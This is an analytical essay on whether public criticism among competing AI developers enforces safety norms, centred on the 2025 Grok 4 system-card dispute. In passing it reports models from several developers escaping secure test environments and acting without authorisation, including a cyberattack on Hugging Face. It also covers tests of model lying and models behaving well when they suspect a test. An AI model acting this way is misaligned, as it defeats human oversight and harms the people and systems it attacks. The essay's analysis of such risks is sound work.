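# Can public criticism among competing AI developers enforce safety norms?

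## What public criticism between AI developers is, and which norms it could enforce

AI developers and their employees sometimes publicly criticise competitors for neglecting safety. In July 2025, for example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and a break with what other major developers did (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Marks had no power to fine xAI, inspect its work or take Grok 4 off the market. Such a post could influence xAI only through other people (customers, job candidates, investors, lawmakers) who might think less of the company, or through xAI's own wish to protect its reputation with them.

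Peer criticism is public criticism of one developer's safety conduct by a competing developer, its executives or its staff. It is a form of shaming, which means publicly naming an actor as a norm-breaker to lower its standing or make it change. The critic accuses the target of breaking a safety norm, a shared expectation about how developers should test, report on, secure or limit their models, whether or not any law requires it. The audience is the people whose reaction can harm the target. Most of these disputes involve frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

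### What developers have promised

Leading developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each new frontier model, reporting its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company-wide written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it does when it finds them. No law required either practice when it began, and both are supported by voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies are not legally obliged to make. Two sets of these commitments come up repeatedly in arguments about which companies have broken their promises.

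Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to the US government in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test their own models for flaws by attacking them, and have outsiders do the same (red-teaming). They would share information about risks, reward people who report weaknesses, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Other promises cover labelling AI-generated sound and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

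The sixth promise is the closest to the Grok 4 dispute. Signatories promised to publish a report for every significant new model release, including the safety evaluations they had conducted. In the July 2023 wording, the promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company releasing a slightly weaker model could argue that it didn't have to publish a report. In September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own best model.

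The UK and South Korean governments secured the second set from sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

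Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments. xAI signed only the Seoul set, as did France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. China's DeepSeek signed neither. So unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI had never promised a report with each major release. At Seoul it had agreed to report its models' capabilities, limitations and proper uses, and to be transparent about its risk assessments, but the text doesn't mention system cards or set a deadline for them. Marks appealed to "industry best practices", which are customs, and a company can dispute a custom more easily than a commitment it signed.

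### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on evidence from before the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 combinations separately. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple last with 13%. On the security of model weights the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Another version of the paper has 53% for the overall average and, in its results, 23% for weight security. The second discrepancy comes from a table that gives Palantir full marks, where the text counts it among the zeros.)

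These scores measure public evidence. A company earned a point only if Wang and colleagues found one of its own public documents demonstrating the practice. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and entered a zero where they found nothing. A zero is fair for the promise to publish reports, because a missing report breaks that promise. The other seven promises did not require companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its weights well may have good security reasons not to describe how. The 17% is therefore best read as a measure of how little outsiders can confirm, and it cannot show how many companies protect their weights badly.

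The method could also overstate how well companies did. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

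Under the reporting promise, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the capability reporting to market forces, which seems right, since developers need little criticism from rivals to advertise their products. Outside pressure matters more for safety results, which companies have less commercial reason to volunteer.

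### Which breaches an outsider can see

A critic can credibly accuse a rival only of things the critic can find out about. Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a safety report or framework. The Seoul list later grew to twenty companies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the framework they had promised. Lateness is somewhat more open to argument. In the months before Grok 4, Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards, though publishing a card late is a different offence from not publishing one.

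Outsiders can only partly judge the quality of the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to judge whether its result holds more generally. Readers also usually can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Journalists and whistleblowers sometimes reveal the missing facts. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, and an OpenAI whistleblower backed the charge. A competitor would have had trouble making that charge from the published material.

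Outsiders can see little of how a developer secures its model weights or how it uses its models internally, for instance to write software or assist research. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm without reaching an outside customer, and that judging these practices requires access to non-public information. Researchers at a rival company know better than most people what to look for, but they have no special right to that information. Disclosure laws, which require developers to publish safety information without prescribing most of the safety measures, can make some of it public.

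When a promise is vague, even a critic with full access to a company might be unable to show that the company broke it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. The White House promises are also vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that a reward scheme for reporting flaws arguably complies even if it excludes many flaws in the models themselves.

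Peer criticism will therefore tend to focus on missing documents. This is a limitation, because a stolen model or a badly supervised internal one could do far more damage than a late report.

### Who is speaking

A company's official criticism, an executive's remark and an employee's post carry different weight. Mistral criticized other developers officially in July 2026, when it told Axios that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone else was itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). An official statement commits the company that issues it and gives readers a reason to compare it with that company's own record.

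Executives speak with much of the same authority, but often more loosely. In September 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the American debate on AI safety as "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This harsh phrase doesn't identify a specific promise that a competitor has broken, so it gives those competitors little to correct.

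An employee's post may be more specific than either and need not represent the employer. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, prefaced his list of what was missing from Grok's documentation with "I work at a competitor, but it's not about competition". Audiences do not always distinguish the employee from the company. Al-Sibai reported posts by two individuals under the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, which attributed their reaction to their employers.

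Staff who criticise their own employer are a boundary case. When a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, two current employees publicly backed some of the claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such criticism may put pressure on a company, perhaps a good deal, but it falls outside peer criticism because no competitor is involved.

Criticism from campaigners, raters and regulators is also separate from criticism between developers. A regulator can have legal powers to back its complaint. A rater applies the same criteria to every company and has no competing model to sell. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, gave Anthropic the best overall mark, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Raters may have commitments of their own. Axios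 notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. In practice the categories overlap. Mistral's statement about closed doors responded to the index that had just placed it last.

### What it would take to enforce a norm

Peer criticism enforces a safety norm when it causes the target to change its conduct in a substantive and lasting way. A critic can embarrass a rival without achieving this.

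Of these, the change is the easiest to establish, at least for visible norms. Apologies and denials do not count as change. Neither does defiance, in which the target refuses to comply, or breaks the norm more openly, because resisting the critic brings its own rewards.

It is harder to show that criticism caused a change. A system card that appears a month after a rival's complaint may already have been in preparation, or journalists, customers or an approaching legal deadline may have prompted it. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in interpreting how companies scored on the White House promises. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Good evidence would include an account from someone who took part in the decision, or a comparison with a similar company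 that nobody had criticised. A critic's own claim to have had an effect is weaker evidence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey of companies was already affecting their internal discussions, and pointed out that more than half of them now answered it. He may be right, but he has a stake in the claim, and a company can answer a survey without making any model safer.

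The demand for substance rules out cosmetic compliance, in which a company meets a norm's formal requirements, such as publishing a report, without adopting the conduct the norm was meant to secure. The Future of Life Institute found something close to this in 2026. Five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the documents sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Displacement, in which a company improves the conduct its critics attacked while less visible conduct deteriorates, would be worse. For example, a company might move staff from securing its model weights to writing system cards, and an outsider who saw only the new system card would count that as a success.

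Finally, the change has to survive the next revision of the company's policy. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some cited what competitors might do. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that had become weaker without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a record of changes.

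## How a rival's criticism could change behaviour

A rival's criticism works mainly through other people, so several things must happen before it changes a developer's behaviour. Someone has to notice a breach, and a critic has to decide to speak. An audience that can penalise the developer has to hear the criticism and believe it. The developer then has to conclude that complying would hurt it less than the audience's reaction.

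If any step fails, the process stops. Carelessness with model weights usually goes unnoticed, so it rarely draws criticism. The complaint about Grok 4 passed the first two steps, and what happened next depended on who heard it and what they could do about it.

The expectation of criticism can also change behaviour. A developer may publish its report on time because it expects a rival to criticise a delay. The public record would then show that the developer complied, but there would be no dispute to observe, so looking only at open disputes misses this part of the effect.

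### What each audience can withhold

Staff and recruits can refuse to work for a developer or join a competitor instead. Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Later evidence comes mostly from staff criticising their own industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. These included a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, which was reason enough to pause. Staff pressure probably helped, but it arose without an accusation from a competitor.

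Leaving also costs employees money. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, gave up his equity because he left after four months and shares vest only after six. Coxon described colleagues who understood the risks and stayed because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. If his account is right, criticising competitors may do more to help a developer keep its own staff than to draw staff away from those competitors.

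Business and government customers can withhold contracts, but there is little public evidence of any of them dropping a developer because a competitor criticised its safety practices. In the most prominent clash between a developer and a large customer, the developer lost the customer by keeping its safety restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI took Anthropic's place in a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Altman maintained that OpenAI's contract had the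 same core limits Anthropic had asked for.

Consumers reacted against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% on 28 February 2026, against a usual 9%. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% that day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app. These changes are large, but a percentage rise in uninstalls does not show how many paying users left or whether they stayed away. Users were also reacting to a military contract, which is easier to understand than a missing system card.

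An earlier episode is closer to criticism by a rival. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before them and, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, stayed in the top ten afterwards. Any Super Bowl advertisement might have lifted downloads, whether or not it criticised a rival. The criticism also concerned something users could see on their own screens, and few safety norms concern anything so visible.

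Investors can respond to a rival's criticism by withholding capital or paying less for shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own listing. Nolan points out that both will have to disclose their risks in the prospectus. At $2 trillion, a 0.1 per cent fall would reduce the company's value by $2 billion, far more than any safety report costs. No one knows whether a competitor's criticism could cause even that small a fall.

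Legislators can hold hearings and replace a norm with a law. They move slowly, and a developer that appeals to them is normally asking for rules that would bind itself as well as its rival. Public attention may speed them up. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk after Coxon's post and calls by AI chief executives for a slowdown. Again, the trigger was a resignation and general warnings, not a specific charge by one developer against another.

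### When complying is cheaper than resisting

A simple inequality shows how the later steps fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers. The target complies if

qL > C + D

where q is the chance that the audience notices and believes the charge, L is the loss the audience then imposes, C is the cost of complying, and D is the reward for defiance. If half of a company's customers hear a charge and two fifths of those believe it, q for a typical customer is 0.2. The other quantities are in millions of dollars.

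| Situation | qL | C + D | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing report: q = 0.2, L = 30, C = 2, D = 0 | 6 | 2 | Publishes it |
| Complying means delaying a launch: C = 100 | 6 | 100 | Refuses |
| A report again, but defiance pays: C = 2, D = 5 | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| The same, with better evidence: q = 0.6 | 18 | 7 | Publishes it |

Better evidence makes the report worthwhile in the last row, but it could never do the same for the delay. Even if everyone in the audience believed the charge, the expected loss would be 30, while the delay would cost 100. At q = 0.2, the audience would have to threaten a loss of more than 500 to make the delay worthwhile. Criticism that easily gets developers to produce documents may therefore have no effect on when they release a model, which matters more for safety.

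The reward for defiance can come from customers or a government opposed to restrictions. The criticism itself can also create a reward. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that criticism from a rival can make resistance popular with the target's own supporters. If so, the choice of critic changes D as well as q.

L in the inequality should include only the loss that the target can still avoid by complying. If customers have already left, or the critic keeps attacking after the report appears, publishing saves the target little. The quality of compliance also depends on what the audience can judge. If a thin report costs 2 and serious testing costs 15, an expected loss of 18 would justify either, but a company whose audience cannot tell them apart has an incentive to choose the thin report. Criticism can therefore lead to cosmetic compliance even when it is accurate and the audience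 cares.

A more elaborate model, from Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues' *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), gives similar results. It simulates developers who choose between making safe and unsafe products, and users who choose whether to adopt them. Safe products cost more to make, and unsafe ones harm the user. Some users adopt every product, some adopt none, and others follow media reports, which are either free and no more accurate than chance, or reliable and costly. Strategies that earn more become more common. Safe development could take hold without government regulation, but it collapsed when reports were too inaccurate, or when safety or reliable reporting cost too much.

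The payoffs in this model explain why. Let B be what a developer earns from a user who adopts its product, c the extra cost of safety, a the accuracy of the reliable reports, and s the share of users who follow them. Safe development then pays better than unsafe development only if

(2a − 1)sB > c

If reports are 90% accurate and a quarter of users follow them, developers choose safety only if it costs less than a fifth of what adoption brings in. Users who adopt everything or refuse everything exert no pressure, because the developer's conduct doesn't affect their choice. Reports that are 50% accurate also create no pressure, because safe developers get bad reports as often as unsafe ones. A critic who attacks every rival regardless of conduct would create no pressure either.

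Another weakness is that once nearly all developers are safe, a user does better by trusting everyone than by paying for reliable reports, so the pressure that made developers safe begins to fade. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a companion study, treated the commentators who produce such reports as players with their own interests, and found that factual reporting could collapse, and unsafe development increase, when they had too little incentive to investigate. Competitors' incentives differ from journalists' because competitors may profit from finding a fault.

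### Why a competitor would speak up

On the same illustrative terms, a company criticises a rival if its gains in competitive position and reputation exceed the expected damage from retaliation and from exposure of its own lapses. Suppose the criticism would bring in 3 in new business and 1 in reputation, against 1 in damage from retaliation and 1 from exposure. The company speaks, because the gains total 4 and the damage totals 2. If it had released a model without a system card the month before, the damage from exposure might be 4, raising the total to 5, and it would keep quiet.

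A developer that is criticised could retaliate with a counter-accusation or a lawsuit, or by ending cooperation on shared security problems. Anyone who remembers the critic's past statements could also expose its failure to live up to them. A critic that has built its reputation on safety has made many such statements for opponents to check. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it then released models that did.

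Employees have different incentives from their companies. A researcher who publicly criticises a rival gains at most a small part of any new business, perhaps through shares, and may annoy an employer who wants to avoid conflict. Conviction and reputation among other researchers probably matter more to them. That may be why the alarm over Grok 4 came from individual staff.

The larger difficulty for a company is that it bears the whole burden of enforcing a norm, while everyone who gains from the norm shares the benefit. If developers generally gain from public trust in system cards, each would prefer that another company criticise xAI. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave a well-known analysis of this free-rider problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

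Axelrod simulated twenty players who could break a norm to gain 3 points, while each of the others lost 1. Any player who saw the breach could punish the offender, who then lost 9 points, but the punisher lost 2. The more successful strategies became more common over time. While many players punished, offenders could expect to lose more than they gained. But players who obeyed the norm and left the punishing to others did better than the punishers, so punishment became rarer, and breaches could return. When Axelrod added a metanorm, under which players who failed to punish a breach could themselves be punished, the norm survived.

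The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and could get the opposite outcome by running it for longer or slightly changing some of the parameters. A metanorm may therefore sustain a norm, but it can't be relied on to do so. Among AI developers, enforcing a metanorm would mean criticising Google, for example, for saying nothing about Grok 4.

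Self-interest can also give a rival a reason to criticise. In Axelrod's simulation, punishers gave up 2 points and got nothing back. A developer that criticises a competitor may win some of its customers or recruits, and this private gain can make it worthwhile to provide a public service. The incentive works best with few competitors. If a criticism costs 2 to make and drives away business worth 4, a sole rival gains all 4 and speaks, but four equal rivals gain only 1 each, less than the cost of speaking, so each would rather another did it.

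The competitive motive that leads a company to criticise a rival also gives the audience a reason to doubt the criticism. Psychologists have found that people value a proposal less because an adversary made it, which they call reactive devaluation. *Cynicism in negotiation* cites American reactions to Soviet disarmament proposals, and research suggesting that consumers who recognise a sales tactic may resist it. The parallel is loose because an accusation isn't an offer, but it would be odd if audiences trusted a competitor's complaints more than its concessions. Boaz Barak of OpenAI evidently expected suspicion when he began his criticism of Grok by denying that it was about competition.

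In the inequality, rivalry makes a charge more likely but lowers q once someone has made it. A critic can recover some credibility by saying things that hurt its own side. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had criticised xAI the year before, wrote that models "from multiple developers" had broken out of secure test environments, as Nolan reported. Anthropic's models were among those that had acted without authorisation. A reader who suspected Marks of commercial motives in 2025 had less reason to suspect them here. However, a cautious company would want to avoid the exposure that such statements bring.

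### Why developers with lapses may keep quiet

Suppose two developers have each neglected the same norm. Either could gain 3 by accusing the other, and would lose 5 if the other accused it. If one makes an accusation, the other no longer has a reason to stay silent and accuses it in return, leaving the first accuser with a net loss of 2. Both developers can foresee this, so they stay silent without ever discussing it.

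*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes the same logic more generally. When parties take turns revealing information, a party may withhold something it would like known because disclosing it would prompt others to reveal more and leave that party worse off. Giving everyone more chances to speak therefore does not necessarily bring out more information.

A developer with a clean record has no such fear, and in this example it would gain 3 and lose nothing by criticising a rival. Developers should therefore be most likely to stay silent where nearly all of them have weaknesses of their own. Weight security may be one such area, given the low scores that Wang and colleagues gave for it. A developer that criticised a rival's security would face questions about its own, and few could have answered them from what they had published.

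Silence is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that everyone complies or that nobody does. An outsider could take the absence of complaints about weight security as reassurance when no developer is complying.

Several things can lead to public criticism where companies would otherwise stay quiet. A newcomer may have no record for rivals to attack. A company loses little by accusing a rival if it expects a journalist to expose its own lapse soon anyway. Employees may speak without permission, and they do not bear most of the losses that keep their employers quiet.

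### When competing claims bring out the truth

Courts and elections rely on opponents to expose each other. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; final version published 1986) examines when this reliance is justified. In the paper's model, interested parties give verifiable information to a decision maker whose choice they want to influence. They can leave out awkward facts but cannot make facts up.

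A developer may disclose its safety results even without a rival's criticism if the customer is sceptical enough. Suppose a safety test gives results from 1, for dangerous, to 10, for safe, and a customer who knows that a developer has a result treats silence as a 1. Every developer with a better result then prefers to publish it, so the customer can infer that those who stay silent have the worst result. This requires the customer to know what the developer could have disclosed and what it wants the customer to believe.

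Rivals matter more when the customer is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough to bring out the whole truth for such a decision maker, but that the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central point, the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known.

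Readers can verify a rival's claim that a document is missing, so the rival's motives hardly matter. Most claims about the quality of testing, the security of model weights or the internal use of models can't be verified this way, and readers have to decide whether to trust the rival.

*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed opponents who advise a decision maker, where the penalty for a false report grows the further it strays from the truth. Each opponent tells the truth some of the time and exaggerates the rest, so the decision maker learns only part of what they know and sometimes chooses wrongly. When the two are evenly matched, the decision maker follows whichever makes the more extreme report, so neither has much incentive to be moderate. If false reports carry no penalty, opponents with conflicting interests convey no information. Arthur Mensch's remark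 about the "negligence" of unnamed competitors comes close to that case, because it was too vague for anyone to prove false.

The effect of a rival's criticism also depends heavily on which facts the rival can produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies whose products each have a 20% chance of working for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if they think a drug will probably work. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish full results, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone drops to 20% while its silent rival rises to 40%, so neither publishes. If each can publish results about the other's drug, however, both do, because each gains by exposing its competitor.

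An AI developer that reports frankly on its own model may lose customers to one that reports nothing, which is a reason for industry-wide norms on system cards. But its researchers can test a competitor's released model and publish what they find. They can't test a competitor's unreleased models, so developers still have an incentive to stay silent about those.

People also need to be sceptical when a developer discloses nothing, and many are not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player held private information and could disclose it to another. Players tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Users of AI models rarely get such feedback, since a badly tested model may work well for months. Most users probably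 do not know that system cards exist, so they draw no conclusion when one is missing.

A rival's criticism can prompt some of this missing suspicion. Marks pointed out that other developers publish safety reports, which told readers how to interpret xAI's silence. AI researchers needed little help with this, so staff and recruits are the best-informed audience for technical criticism. Investors can hire experts to advise them. Consumers are the least equipped to judge such criticism, although their reaction to a dispute that required no technical knowledge was the most visible of 2026.

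The remaining requirement, opposed interests, seems to be only partly met. Developers compete for customers and staff, and each would benefit from proof that a rival had been reckless. But none gains much from evidence that all frontier models are insecure, or that no company can reliably control the systems it is building. Perhaps no developer wants the truth known about such problems. Coxon's complaint was of this kind, since it concerned both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it became public because an employee was willing to give up his shares.

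## What AI developers changed after being criticised

The dispute over Grok 4 is a rare case in which staff at competing developers asked a rival for a specific document, a system card, and the rival later published it. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025 and the card on 20 August. The criticism may have contributed, but xAI had several other reasons to publish.

### Six weeks without a system card

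xAI was already late with its safety framework when it released Grok 4. The framework was due under the Seoul commitments before the French summit of February 2025. On 10 February, the day the summit opened, xAI (2025) issued a draft that would apply only to "future models not currently in development". Its limits were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 50%)". That month the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, listed xAI among the signatories that had not fully kept their Seoul promises. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but missed that deadline too (Çelebi, 2025).

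The day before xAI launched Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk and his team never mentioned this in their hour-long demonstration of the new model, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). They released Grok 4 without a system card, as they had done with earlier versions.

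Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic posted their criticism over the following week. As Al-Sibai reported, besides criticising the missing card, Barak wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified the emotional dependence chatbots can already create. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reporting, but said they at least did something to test their models before release and document the findings, while xAI did not.

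Marks could see that xAI had not published a report, but not whether it had run any tests. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not respond when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would be released.

xAI moved faster on problems that ordinary users could see. It apologised for the Hitler posts. When Grok 4 turned out to be searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the change within about a week of the launch. Marks had complained about those searches too, but anyone with an account could reproduce them. The missing card, which mattered mainly to specialists, took another five weeks to appear.

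### What xAI published in August

On 20 August xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a finished framework and published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which included test results that a customer or regulator could use. Grok 4 outscored human experts on finding errors in biological laboratory procedures (47% to 38%) and on practical virology (60% to 22%). xAI described the model's biology skills as the area of highest concern and reported that it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It did not say when it had run the tests, so the card could not settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks.

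The February draft gave example limits for several of the tests that xAI later reported. The version of Grok 4 sold to businesses exceeded all of those limits.

| Test | Example limit, February 2025 | Grok 4's score, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 60% |
| Errors in lab procedures (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |
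| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |

In the finished framework, xAI replaced these limits with a commitment that its models would answer no more than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Dropping the limits looks bad, but xAI had offered the figures only as examples and had left it unclear whether they applied before or after safeguards. The scores in the table come from tests with the safeguards off.

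For loss of control, meaning a model that escapes or resists human direction, the framework set a single limit. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A tester asks the model a question in a setting that encourages lying, then asks it again neutrally to see what the model appears to believe. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which was within xAI's limit.

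In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, criticised both the limit and the choice of test. He pointed out that a model can avoid lying on MASK without being honest, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. An earlier model, Grok 2, had lied on 63% of questions and answered honestly on only 14%. His more serious objection was that MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions favour a lie. Safety researchers worry about a model with goals of its own that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, and such a model could score perfectly on MASK. xAI partly conceded this in the framework, acknowledging that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

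The February draft already gave the 50% figure as an example, so xAI did not invent it to fit Grok 4's result, but xAI kept the figure once it had that result.

xAI changed little in what it said about security. In February it said it intended to introduce protections that would stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models, and in August it said it "has implemented" them, but it offered no evidence. Stein-Perlman thought the claim implausible and suggested ways to support it, such as letting an auditor examine the company's security and comment publicly. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code. Neither incident proves that outsiders could steal the model weights, but both make xAI's claim harder to believe.

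The system card also changed after publication. The first version credited some of the testing to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. It included the institute's finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. On 21 or 22 August xAI removed the institute's name and the paragraph containing this finding, without announcing the change or updating the card's date of 20 August. It kept the reassuring claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at hacking. The reason may be innocent (perhaps the institute had not agreed to be named), but readers could no longer see who had done the testing or what its less favourable result was.

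Stein-Perlman's own trials suggest that Grok 4 became somewhat safer. A week after xAI described its new safeguards, the model still answered a direct request for instructions for making the nerve agent sarin. The following week it refused. He doubted that the new filters would stop a persistent user, and xAI had reported no attempt by human testers to get past them. There is less sign that xAI acted on Barak's complaint about the companion mode, since it reported no test for emotional dependence in the card.

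### Why xAI published when it did

xAI plainly changed its conduct, and the change had some substance, if less than the documents suggested. Causation is the difficult part of the test. xAI did not explain its timing, so any answer has to rely on dates and comparisons.

The Seoul promise and the overdue draft are good explanations for the framework, which had been due since February and which xAI would probably have finished eventually without criticism from Barak or Marks. They explain the system card less well. At Seoul, xAI had also promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments, which is much of what a system card contains, but that promise had no deadline, and xAI had released several models without acting on it.

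The EU's code of practice fits the timing better. This voluntary code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act and includes commitments to keep a safety framework and to report to European officials on the most advanced models. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, since the Act's duties for such models began on 2 August. On 31 July xAI said it would sign the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission lists no other chapter as signed by xAI. xAI published the documents 20 days later. In the card, it noted that Grok 4 was available to customers "including in the EU", which suggests that Europeans were among the intended readers. Even so, the Act gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, so no European deadline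 forced xAI to publish a card for Grok 4 that month.

Pressure from government customers seems a weaker explanation. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million on 14 July, five days after the launch, so it evidently did not insist on a public system card first. Other buyers may have cared more. When Microsoft (2025) offered Grok 4 to businesses through its cloud service, it referred them to xAI's card for the model's test results. A company that wants to sell through Microsoft therefore has a commercial use for such a card, regardless of criticism from rivals.

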